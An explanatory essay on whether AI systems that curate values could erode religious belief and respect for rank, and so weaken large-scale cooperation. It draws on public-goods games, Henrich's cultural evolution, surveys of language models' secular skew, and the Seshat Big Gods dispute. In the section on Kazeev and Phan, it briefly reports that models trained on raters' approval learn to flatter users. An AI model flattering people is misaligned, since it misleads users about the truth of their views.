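# Would discarding religious and hierarchical values during an AI transition weaken human cooperation?

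## When does cooperation depend on a value?

Large-scale cooperation is cooperation among many people, most of them unrelated strangers, as when taxpayers fund a hospital in another city or traders ship goods before anyone has paid. Its extent varies greatly between societies, and anthropologists, psychologists and economists disagree about what sustains it. Some partly attribute it to values, the standards people use to judge what is good or right and to guide what they do. They mostly mean belief in gods who punish wrongdoing and respect for hierarchy, a lasting order of rank in which some people may command others. Other scholars regard both as by-products of ordinary human psychology, or as tools rulers used to exploit their subjects.

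AI makes the dispute practical. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing how culture varies, how people pass it on and which parts of it survive. AI systems thus take part in value curation. Value curation is any process that selects which values people pass on, whether the selection is deliberate or a side effect of how developers train AI systems and people use them.

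Curation can happen without anyone intending it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and forbade the chatbot to recommend anything. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, the chatters then put 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight on personal goals relative to values that govern relations with others. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task. The effect was modest and appeared on a questionnaire, and the researchers did not measure whether the chatters cooperated less. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that language models, which learn from what people have already written, will instead conserve present-day norms.

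If curation did remove belief in gods or respect for rank, the harm to cooperation would depend on whether that value had supported cooperation and whether anything else in place did the same.

### Ten people and a common pot

Suppose ten people have ten coins each. Without knowing what the others will do, each person either keeps the coins or puts all ten into a common pot. A banker doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten players, including any who gave nothing. If everyone gives, the pot of 100 becomes 200 and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each ends with 10. If nine give and one does not, the pot of 90 becomes 180 and everyone receives 18, so the player who kept ten coins ends with 28. That player is a free rider, someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it.

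A player who puts 10 coins in the pot gets back only 2, because the pot is doubled and split equally among the ten players. Giving therefore costs 8 coins, whatever the other nine do. Players who care only about coins will all keep theirs and end with 10 each, though every one of them would prefer the 20 they would each have if everyone gave.

Now add a penalty. If a player thinks that it will strike a free rider with probability *p* and cost *s* coins, then giving becomes the better choice, on average, once

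*p* × *s* > 8.

This inequality does not depend on who imposes the penalty or whether the penalty exists. A court that fines free riders 20 coins must convince players that it catches more than two in five of them. If the players believe in a god who sees everything, a threatened penalty of nine coins is enough.

The Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, gives a living example. On the Indonesian island of Siberut, Mentawai farmers believe that a Crocodile Spirit punishes people who fail to share food properly within their clan. The spirit's interest stops there, so fear of it does nothing for dealings with outsiders. The Big Gods hypothesis, the claim that belief in powerful moralizing gods helped societies to grow large and cooperative, concerns gods with a much wider jurisdiction. (A moralizing god is a god or spirit believed to care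 how people treat each other and to punish wrongdoing.)

The problem is worse in larger groups. With a thousand players and the same doubling, a player who gives 10 coins loses 9.98 of them, and a thousand people are harder to watch than ten. Full cooperation gains the ten players 100 coins between them, so a court that costs more than that is not worth having. Religious enforcement can be expensive too, as with the rituals the Mentawai hold to appease the spirit.

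A value can also work without an outside penalty. Henrich points out that people internalize norms, the rules of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and punish each other for breaking. A player who would feel worse about cheating than about losing 8 coins will give anyway. Conscience, courts and belief in gods all counter the same 8-coin incentive to cheat, so the effect of removing one depends on how strongly the others counter it.

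### Practices that work for reasons nobody knows

Most societies got their gods and ranks through cultural evolution, not by calculating payoffs like these. Cultural evolution is change in beliefs and practices over generations as people copy some more than others, or as some survive better than others. Within a single group, it can favour free riders. A free rider among nine givers ends up with 28 coins while each giver has 18, so people who copy the richest player will keep their coins too. But a group of givers does better than a group of free riders, with 20 coins per member compared with 10. Cultural group selection is the spread of a practice because groups that have it outgrow or outlast groups that don't, or because other groups imitate them. It favours giving only if it works faster than free riding spreads within each group. Henrich argues that competition between groups has shaped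 religions and rituals in this way.

The process can leave people with practices that work even though they cannot explain how, which is called causal opacity. Henrich's standard example comes from his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes at length. Bitter manioc, a root crop, releases cyanide when people eat it unprocessed. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them. This work takes up about a quarter of their day. A woman who doubted the need for all these steps might try just boiling the roots. This would remove the bitterness and give her more time for her children, and nobody would fall ill that week. Years or decades later, her family would begin to show signs of chronic poisoning,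 including goitre and paralysis of the legs.

The introduction of manioc to West Africa was a rough test of this. The Portuguese brought the crop there in the early seventeenth century, but not the methods for processing it. *Tradition Is Smarter Than You Are*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, quotes a passage in which Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups have since developed effective processing techniques, but these are spreading slowly.

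Henrich argues that people put up with drudgery they cannot justify because natural selection favoured learners who trust what they inherit over what they can work out themselves. Such learners copy what successful, healthy and prestigious people do, including steps that look useless. In experiments where someone opens a puzzle box and adds a few plainly irrelevant pokes and taps, children and adults copy those too, even when they are alone and even after the experimenters have told them not to. Adding wood ash to maize releases the vitamin niacin and prevents the disease pellagra, but cooks in the Americas who do this told interviewers that the ash was just their "custom" and not necessary.

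Researchers disagree about how far a practice can develop without people understanding why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory work in which participants improved on what they inherited by copying successful solutions, without an accurate idea of why they worked. But *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that a second study using the same framework found that understanding helped. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* responds to Henrich more directly, arguing that blind copying works while circumstances stay the same, but that someone who must adapt a technique to new materials needs to know why the old one worked. The Scholar's Stage raises a related worry that modern societies remake their whole way of life within two or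 three generations, before trial and error can produce suitable customs. Some inherited customs probably accumulated by chance, and nobody can identify those by inspection.

Moving from food to morals is also difficult because a chemist can measure the cyanide in a root, but no comparable test exists for the fear of God.

### The argument for caution

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Thing* (1929), by the English Catholic writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a gate across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the use is. Chesterton accepted that some gates can be removed, since someone who knows how an institution arose may rightly find that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that it no longer serves them.

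The rule assumes that someone put the gate there for a reason. But customs that arose through cultural evolution may have had no designer, and no one may ever have known the reason for them. A reformer who asks what the wood ash is for will be told only that it is the custom. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid any change to such customs until scientists could explain them.

The economist Friedrich Hayek discussed such customs, which nobody designed, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that rules such as respect for property and the family allow the groups that keep them to grow, but that the benefit takes many generations to appear and the people who follow the rules cannot see it. The rules also conflict with instinct and, later, with clever criticism. People therefore needed some other reason to keep obeying them, and in his view belief in spirits who punish transgressors provided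 it. Hayek, an agnostic, suggested calling some of these beliefs "symbolic truths" as a gesture of appreciation, and thought that their loss creates great difficulties even now.

He hedged the claim by writing that the growing order might become dependent on religion "for a time", which allows that the dependence may end. He also saw no intrinsic link between religion and the useful rules. Many founders of religions opposed property and the family, and on his account only the religions that supported both survived. He thought it naive to imagine a wise elite selecting morals for the masses, because nobody can observe the effects of morals well enough to do it. That objection applies to anyone who would use AI to select values, including someone who wants to preserve religious ones.

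Hayek called these remarks informal, and he tested none of them. He judged a set of rules by how many people it keeps alive, not by how well they cooperate or live. A sympathetic economist who attended a 1982 conference on the draft wrote in *Hayek and the Forces of History* that the last step seems to require "a faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process". That faith is hard to reconcile with Henrich's observation that the reputations and punishments that support cooperation have also sustained footbinding. According to *A Fatal Concession*, leaders of nearly every strand of Christianity now put social justice, an idea Hayek had attacked as a mirage, at the heart of their message. If so, a religion can keep its believers but stop upholding the rules for which Hayek valued it.

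### Belief, practice and institution

"Religion" can mean a belief (God sees theft), a practice attached to it (worship, fasting, oaths) or an institution that runs the practice (a church, a temple, a priesthood). Each can disappear without the others. Hayek spoke well of clerics who had begun to doubt parts of their doctrine but kept preaching it, because they expected people who lost their faith to behave worse. In such a case the belief has gone, at least among the clergy, but the church and its services continue. When a government closes the monasteries, people can still fear hell, and a sceptic who attends church every Sunday keeps the practice without the belief. Hierarchy can likewise be divided into the view that rank deserves respect, the habit of obeying, and the offices whose holders give orders.

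Cooperation might depend on a belief, a practice or an institution. If players in the coin game give because they fear a god, it depends on the belief. If they give because their neighbours watch them at a weekly meal, it depends on the practice. If a church keeps the accounts and expels cheats, a secular office with the same powers could perhaps replace it. The same possibility arises with Bali's water temples, whose priests helped to time the irrigation of rice fields.

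Sometimes a useful practice is hard to keep without the belief behind it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map to the herd. Henrich suggests that the ritual may have helped by sending hunters off in random directions, so that the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. A hunter who knew this could in principle throw dice instead, but Henrich thinks hunters who lost the belief would more likely drop the ritual or overrule it whenever they had a hunch.

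### Four cases

A value can stand in any of four relations to cooperation, and it need not stand in the same one everywhere.

Cooperation may still depend on a religious value when a court also punishes free riders. If a free rider in the coin game expects to lose 5 coins to a court and 5 to a god, the combined penalty exceeds the 8 coins needed to deter free riding, but neither penalty is enough alone. If people then stop believing in the god, they stop giving, even though the court works as well as before.

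A value may also have been *needed once*, to build a large society, but not be needed to keep it. Suppose that the players are sure to meet again and can exclude a free rider from the next round. If the others are giving, an excluded player gets 10 coins instead of 20, and that loss of 10 is more than the 8 saved by cheating. The threat has no force before people cooperate, because there is nothing to be excluded from. Fear of a god could therefore start the giving, and the threat of exclusion could then sustain it without the fear. Such a society can lose the belief safely, though it might need the belief again if cooperation ever collapsed.

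A value is *replaceable* if its function is still needed but a functional substitute, meaning a different belief, practice or institution, can serve it. A court that threatens an expected loss of nine coins can sustain cooperation as well as belief in a god who threatens the same loss. Timing then matters, because players who stop believing in the god ten years before the court becomes effective will spend those ten years with 10 coins each.

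Finally, the value may have been *useless or harmful* all along. Belief in a god who cares only about diet does not raise the expected penalty for cheating. If a god's priests take 12 of each giver's 20 coins, believers are left with 8, worse off than people who never cooperated.

Different findings would point to each:

| Case | Order in history | People who hold the value today | Places that lost it |
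|---|---|---|---|
| Still needed | Value in place as societies grow | Cooperate more, even where courts are strong | Cooperation falls and stays down |
| Needed once | Value comes before growth | Cooperate no more than others | No fall |
| Replaceable | Value or a substitute in place as societies grow | Cooperate more mainly where courts are weak | Falls only where nothing took over |
| Useless or harmful | Value follows growth, or is unrelated to it | Cooperate no more than others, or less | No fall, or a rise |

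We cannot tell from history alone whether societies still need a value or only needed it once, because in either case the value would have been present before the growth. Comparing places that lost the value is more informative, if some had a working substitute and others had none. Even then, a value seldom disappears without other changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart for the view that scarcity in people's early years favours conformity, and stability favours autonomy. A country that grows rich may therefore lose its religion and improve its courts in the same decades. If cooperation holds steady, religion will look useless even though the courts took over its role. As in the Tukanoan mother's experiment, a fall in cooperation might take a generation to show.

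A wrong diagnosis does more harm if nobody can reverse it. Tomašev and colleagues model people who adapt their values to changing circumstances while AI assistants pull them back towards a running average of their past values. If circumstances drift steadily and nothing else interferes, the model implies that people trail behind by a distance proportional to 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its average. If α is four times λ, people lag five times as far behind as they would without assistants. The study uses equations and simulations, not measurements of a real population. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers a more extreme possibility, in which advanced AI uses digital error correction to preserve a chosen set of values almost without drift. That would be lock-in, meaning that a set of values or institutions has become very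 hard to change. By contrast, the African farmers who received manioc without instructions could keep experimenting, and some found a method that works.

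## Which values would AI systems discard, and how?

Suppose a boy has stolen money from his employer and asks a chatbot what to do. His grandmother would have told him that God saw him take it. The chatbot might reject her belief as false by replying that no god watches thieves, or as morally wrong by replying that frightening people with hell is cruel. Or it might discuss only trust, the law and ways to pay the money back. Then the belief is lost through neglect, without any argument for the grandmother to answer.

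A chatbot can discard respect for rank in the same ways. It can dispute that elders know better, condemn obedience as oppressive, or give advice as though only the boy's own wishes mattered.

### What models answer when asked about values

Most measurements of models' values use a questionnaire designed for people. The World Values Survey has questioned people in more than 100 countries since 1981. Researchers combine ten of its items into two scores and use them to plot each country on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival", a concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, equality and a say in public life. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten items, which include the importance of God, respect for authority, and the qualities that children should learn at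 home, such as religious faith, obedience and independence. A model's position on the traditional-secular axis is therefore a fair measure of how its answers treat religious and hierarchical values.

Early results leaned heavily in one direction. In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map, and all five fell in the secular, self-expressive corner with Scandinavia and Western Europe, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Atari and colleagues had earlier compared a model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, IT Brief Australia reports. They later repeated the test with newer models and in Spanish, and IT Brief New Zealand describes the results as largely unchanged.

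The skew persists in 2026, though not in every model. *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models, and *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces much of the article. The blogger reads the chart as showing that most models' answers were more secular, and favored personal freedom more, than those of even the Western democracies. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception. It also scored high on personal freedom, but its answers on religion and tradition were more traditional than those of nearly every country.

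Models also resemble each other more than people do. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 survey respondents. They scored both on ten values from a standard psychological scheme, including tradition, conformity and self-direction. Most models differed more from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries differ from each other. Of 21 models examined more closely, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any nation. Most of the large commercial models scored close to a type of person the researchers call the "Dynamic Challenger", who prizes excitement, power and independence and who made up about a tenth of the respondents. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a different type, "Conventional Authority", so the evidence that models' values vary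 little is stronger than the evidence about which values they favor.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested authority and purity more specifically by giving 21 models 116 short scenes of misconduct that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. In one scene, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. On average, the models rated offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity (which includes sexual and bodily purity) less severely than the Americans did, and offences against care, fairness and liberty more severely. For almost every company, the ratings of the larger, more capable models differed more from the Americans' than those of the smaller models did. The newest models tested date from 2025, so this trend may have stopped or reversed since, and Kirgis had only one human sample for comparison.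 *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models can show different moral profiles when questioned in different languages.

Direct questions may understate the skew. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned survey items into 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measured the probability that a model assigned to each option. Three small open models gave more secular and self-expressive answers to the dilemmas than to the direct questions. The dilemmas are an imperfect substitute for the survey questions, since among 65 Vietnamese volunteers, survey answers predicted the matching dilemma choices for only six of ten topics.

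Dang and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to push them along one axis of the map, and the models moved along the other axis too. People's positions on the two axes are also correlated. So a developer who adjusts a model to favour personal freedom may unintentionally make it more secular.

### Models can describe values that they do not apply

Ignorance of people's values does not explain the skew. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four recent models how people in 40 named countries would answer the survey. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the paper's map, and the models missed the countries' true positions by only 0.15 to 0.24 units. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus placed countries too close to self-expression. But GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini 3.6 Flash placed them about 0.05 units too close to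 tradition.

One reason may be that the models' descriptions are out of date. They best matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and in countries that had changed steadily, they captured only 45% to 68% of the change. A chatbot that describes Thai beliefs to Thais may therefore slightly slow change in those beliefs, much as the assistants do in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

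However, a user who asks for marriage advice without naming a country gets the default, and other cues change it little. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open models to answer the survey as an average person in one of 234 occupations. For most fields of work, the answers stayed on the self-expressive side of the map, near Protestant Europe. Even jobs in religion and theology moved the answers only as far as the English-speaking countries.

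*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found that when an expert admitted that the mechanism behind a belief was a mystery, people became less confident in their religious beliefs. Models playing the part of those same people kept their religious confidence steady and lowered their confidence in science instead. When shown obscure New Age statements, adults in 24 countries trusted a scientist more than a spiritual leader, while the models favoured the spiritual leader unless the text used the vocabulary of physics. The models separated religion and science more strictly than people do. A model like that can confine religion to its own subject without calling any religious belief false.

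### How the skew gets in

A language model's values depend heavily on the text it first learns from. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. It rated God as extremely important and favoured law and order more strongly than any of the 25 leading models. Developers who train a model mainly on recent English text are in effect selecting against the values of 1930, whether or not they intend to.

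Governments can use the same route to strengthen deference. The magazine describes a study in which Hannah Waight of the University of Oregon and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government.

Developers then refine the model with the help of raters, people who compare two answers and pick the better one. This can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that does not mention prayer. If the developer trains the model to give whichever answer most raters would pick, the model will leave prayer out nearly every time, not 60 times in 100. This may help explain why models give less varied answers than any nation, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much is due to the text and how much to the raters.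 Kirgis's test could not separate them. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examined early models, from before companies added much fine-tuning, and found that they could already invert or overwrite values along cultural lines, so the raters can't be the only cause.

The companies also write down how their models should behave. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and found almost no mention of religion in either. Both do contain general rules that cover it. Under the Model Spec, models should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people of many religions and traditions and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Each document also ranks the company, the businesses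 that build on its model, and the users, but does not include parents or priests in that ranking.

Rules like these protect a religious view once a user has raised it. They do much less when nobody raises it.

### What users hear, and whether it changes them

Wingate and colleagues, most of whom work at religious universities, tried to measure how often AI models mention religion. They gathered 343 questions on topics such as grief, marriage and lying to friends, many of them from real chats. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and the typical reply was "maybe". Then they put 150 of the questions to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An answer was supposed to score 1 if it mentioned a religion, religious practice or religious leader even once, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve.

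That number exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. The scoring also seems to have been stricter than the rule. The researchers present one GPT-5.4 answer as having no religion, although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. People may also expect religion in an answer that doesn't need it. The Americans expected it to come up in reply to "How old is the universe?", but most scientists would be content with the 13.8 billion years that GPT-5.4 gave. Still, one in twelve is a low rate for a list that includes what happens after we die.

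AI systems may neglect some faiths more than others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked commercial models about converting from one religion to another and then reversed the pair. The models consistently responded more warmly to some conversions than to the reverse. Some of this may be reasonable, since religions differ in how readily they accept converts and in what they demand of them. But a user wavering between two faiths may get more encouragement in one direction than the other.

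Whether any of this changes what users value is much less certain. Rahman and colleagues measured a shift towards personal goals after a short chat, but it had almost gone by the next task. The effect on political views was stronger in an experiment by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and others, which *The Economist* also describes. Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican slant became much more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans moved the other way when the model leaned Democratic. Religious beliefs may or may not be harder to change than views on policy.

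If advice did have a lasting effect, it would change users' values and also make users more alike. Suppose two people rate the importance of obeying one's parents at 2 and 8 out of 10, and both consult a model whose answers correspond to a 3. If each conversation moves them a tenth of the way towards the model, the first leaves them at 2.1 and 7.5. Their average falls from 5 to 4.8, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 5.4. After ten conversations the gap would be about 2. If the effect fades before the next conversation, the gap returns to 6 each time. The gap would also close more slowly if one of them used Grok and the other a more secular model.

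### When machines take over the work

A value can fade without any chatbot discussing it if people stop needing the practice that taught it. An apprentice defers to a master partly because the master has the skill and controls the job. If a machine supplies the skill, the apprentice has less reason to defer at work and may grow up with less of the habit. Worries about gradual disempowerment apply the same reasoning to states and firms that no longer need people's labour.

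There is some evidence of such a process for religion. *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) used four datasets covering more than three million people. Religion declined faster in nations and metropolitan regions with greater exposure to robots and AI, and among individuals with greater exposure. The main results held after adjusting for wealth and for other technologies such as electricity and telecommunications, and an experiment supported them. The researchers suggest that people have long turned to gods and clergy for help with problems beyond human power, and that this help seems less necessary where machines solve such problems.

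Most of this evidence is correlational, and places that automate also change in other ways that adjustments can't fully capture. The study also measured religiosity, not cooperation. But if Jackson and colleagues are right, a company's AI product would gradually weaken religion by being useful, even if the company filled its training data with scripture.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) fears that systems built to maximize something measurable will destroy the practices around it. The analogy comes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how German foresters in the eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced rows of timber trees. Timber production rose, and foresters elsewhere copied the method. But the foresters had also cleared away the undergrowth and everything that lived in it. The soil degraded, storms and disease did more damage,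 and the full harm became visible only after several generations. The analogy is vivid but proves little about religion or rank. Some of what grows in a forest can be removed without harm, and the analogy gives no way to tell whether the same is true of a particular custom.

### A case for discarding values on purpose

The losses described so far would be mostly accidental, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should exclude some widely held values deliberately. With current methods, they write, a company could train a model to share the outlook of a techno-optimist, a party official or a devout traditionalist, but it should do none of these. Instead, it should hold the model to a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and it means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results rather than by how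 pleased the user feels. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the model may pursue that goal. If no answer respects all three limits, the model should refuse, so it may not lie to people for their own good, even when the lie would work.

Kazeev and Phan base part of their argument on the gap between what people say they want and what they reward. People say they want the truth, but raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter. The larger part of the argument is about societies, where they hold that values and institutions sustain each other, for better or worse. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine people in ten say that getting a job through personal connections is common. Where that is so, using connections is sensible, and a model that adapted to local practice would help people do it, which would help preserve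 the system that made connections necessary.

They also point out that many people hold values that the AI companies publicly reject. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality, and large populations accept wife-beating in some circumstances, the death penalty for leaving Islam, or segregation by caste. A model that faithfully represented everyone's values would have to endorse these wherever they prevail. Kazeev and Phan would drop them as wrong or harmful, and say so openly.

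Much would survive, since a model could adapt its language, manners and assumptions about holidays and diet to the user. It could also give different advice where populations legitimately differ, such as on individualism and collectivism. Kazeev and Phan call it incompetent to give career advice that assumes individualism to someone who does not share it, or to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age. The default answers of many current models fall short of that standard.

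The proposal's effect on belief in God and respect for rank is less clear. The proposal allows a value to vary between users if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and neither side breaches the floor. No benchmark settles whether a god punishes theft, so a model could presumably discuss that belief with believers on their own terms, though it could not present the punishment as an established fact. If a believer claimed that last year's flood was a punishment for theft, the accuracy rule might require the model to say that the evidence is lacking. Deference to grandparents would probably survive too, but rank that exempts its holders from the law probably would not, because for Kazeev and Phan lawfulness means that the same rules apply to everyone.

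A large grey area lies between these. When Kazeev and Phan defend the floor, they list gender roles among the values to exclude because no external benchmark exists for them. But the lack of a benchmark also qualifies a value as a legitimate difference, so a wife's deference to her husband could be either excluded or accepted as a legitimate difference.

They answer the objection that customers will abandon a model that corrects them for one that flatters them. Companies already treat flattery as a defect, they reply, and the harm flattering models do may change what customers and regulators want. They also reject the charge that the floor is undemocratic, because majorities have often endorsed discrimination and training on "human preferences" means training on the preferences of whichever raters a company hired. They concede that the floor comes out of a Western tradition, but argue that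 accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, wherever the desire for them came from. For the same reason, they prefer checks that anyone can run today to coherent extrapolated volition, which aims at what humanity would want if it knew and understood more.

A harder problem is that the floor includes no check for whether cooperation depends on a value. Kazeev and Phan call the rule of law a precondition of large-scale cooperation. They say inherited values come from pressures that favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion, not the success of large societies. Supporters of the Big Gods hypothesis believe almost the opposite about religion. If they are right, removing fear of God may lower cooperation because nothing else in place serves the same function, yet the floor would give that value no special protection.

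Kazeev and Phan's own evidence gives a reason to worry about this. They cite research showing that descendants of the populations hit hardest by the African slave trades still trust other people less, and that Italian cities which governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic spirit. They conclude that values have effects of their own, and that reformers who change the rules but not people's expectations often see the old order return. They use this mainly to explain why bad values persist. But good values can also support institutions such as courts and tax systems, so removing those values could weaken the institutions. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor in successive versions, with reasons, so that outsiders can challenge it. Developers could then reverse a mistake, as long as someone noticed the damage and traced it to the right cause.

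## Did belief in moralizing gods come before large societies?

The Big Gods hypothesis holds that fear of watchful gods allowed strangers to cooperate on a large scale. If so, people should have feared such gods before their societies grew large, or at least while they were growing. Since 2019, two groups of researchers have argued over whether the historical record supports this.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

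In his 2013 book *Big Gods*, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that belief in moralizing gods helped societies grow large. People in a city can't all watch each other as villagers can. In his account, people who believe that a god sees every theft steal less when no human is looking, so their groups can grow larger without falling apart. The belief then spreads by cultural group selection.

The idea would explain why studies reviewed in *Gods are watching and so what* found that larger and more stratified societies were more likely to have gods who punish wrongdoing. But according to the paper, these studies rely on old ethnographies with many gaps and on dated coding schemes, some of which counted a moralizing god only if it had also created the world.

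The hypothesis has changed since 2013. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an early version, in which belief in supernatural punishment drove the first rise of complex societies, from one that Norenzayan, Henrich and others published in 2016. In the later version, ideas about gods began as by-products of ordinary thinking, such as the habit of seeing minds and purposes everywhere. Some of these ideas happened to help groups cooperate, and competition between groups then gradually combined them with regular rituals, demanding fasts and marks of membership. Religion became one of several things that helped large societies consolidate, along with markets, clans and inherited leadership, and those societies helped spread the religion.

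The early version is easier to refute, since a few well-documented societies that became large without moralizing gods would be strong evidence against it. The later version allows some of the beliefs to spread only after a group has expanded, so evidence about which came first weakens it less.

### A million people first

To test the hypothesis, researchers needed to follow many societies through time. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and others founded the Seshat databank in 2011 for this kind of work. Its staff and expert advisers turn what historians and archaeologists know about past societies into coded entries for each century.

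Whitehouse, François and colleagues used the Seshat database to study 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019). They combined 51 measures, including population, layers of government and the use of money, into a single score for social complexity, on which Qing China around 1900 scores 1. They counted a society as having moralizing gods if its people believed in a creator who enforced morality, or in any supernatural force, such as karma, that punished unfairness, disloyalty or failure to return favours.

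Twelve regions had complexity scores from both before and after the first record of belief in moralizing gods. In these regions, complexity rose more than five times as fast before that record as after it. In ten of them, the first record came within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to a population of about a million. The earliest case was Egypt, around 2800 BC. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that belief in moralizing gods was not a prerequisite for complex societies.

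They anticipated the objection that earlier beliefs might have gone unrecorded. They replied that in nine of the twelve regions, people had been writing for an average of 400 years before the first evidence of moralizing gods. This weakens the objection a little, but a society can use writing for centuries before recording what its gods care about, and those texts may then be lost.

### What happens when unknown becomes absent

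In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues checked the data behind the 2019 analysis. These critics included Norenzayan and Henrich, the hypothesis's main defenders. Of the 801 observations in the analysis, 490 (61%) had originally been marked "unknown" for moralizing gods, and only 12 recorded a known absence. The analysis code changed every unknown to an absence, and the published methods did not mention this.

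The missing data were concentrated in small societies, where they mattered most. Of 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only eight contained any information about moralizing gods, so the evidence that small societies lacked such gods consisted almost entirely of missing data.

A hypothetical region with two possible histories shows why this matters. In history A, people come to fear a moralizing god while their society is still small. In history B, they do so only after their population passes a million. In both, the earliest surviving texts come from the fifth century.

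| Century | Population | Believers in history A? | Believers in history B? | Surviving texts | Code under the 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | No | No | None | Absent |
| 2 | 20,000 | Yes | No | None | Absent |
| 3 | 90,000 | Yes | No | None | Absent |
| 4 | 300,000 | Yes | No | None | Absent |
| 5 | 1,200,000 | Yes | Yes | Temple hymns | Present |
| 6 | 1,500,000 | Yes | Yes | Temple hymns | Present |

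The two histories produce identical codes. A researcher who reads the last column will conclude that belief in the god began after the population passed a million, even if history A is the true one. A researcher who instead deletes the unknown centuries has only centuries 5 and 6 left, when people believed in the god in both histories, and so cannot tell which came first.

The result also depends heavily on exact dates. In the table, moving the god's arrival back one century, to century 4, puts the jump from 300,000 people to 1.2 million after the arrival instead of before it. Beheim and colleagues made the same change in the real data and reran the original test. The result reversed, and complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. In the century before the recorded arrival, complexity had jumped by 39% on average, compared with about 7% per century over the previous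 700 years.

Conquest caused some of these jumps. In the data, the Deccan region of India has 20,000 people in 400 BC, 18 million a century later, and 20,000 again a century after that. An empire ruled the region in between, and for that period the coders gave the Deccan the whole empire's population, writing and gods. Its complexity score rose from 0.31 to 0.88 and then fell back to 0.31. In the test, the rise counted as growth before the gods and the fall as decline after them. When Beheim and colleagues left out the three regions with such conquests but kept the original dates, complexity still rose about twice as fast before the gods as after. Conquest therefore explains much, but not all, of the fivefold difference.

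*Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, a first reply from the Seshat side, objected to moving the dates. It argued that where an already complex society brought moralizing gods to a region by conquest or trade, historians know roughly when the gods arrived, so it makes no sense to date them a century earlier. The objection is fair for places like the Deccan. But Beheim and colleagues also ran the analysis moving the dates only in the six regions where the gods had not come by conquest or mission, and got similar results.

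They then tried three standard treatments of missing data, including analysing only the known cases. Under all three, moralizing gods became likely at populations far below a million. One model dated their arrival to about 960 years before the first record, give or take two centuries.

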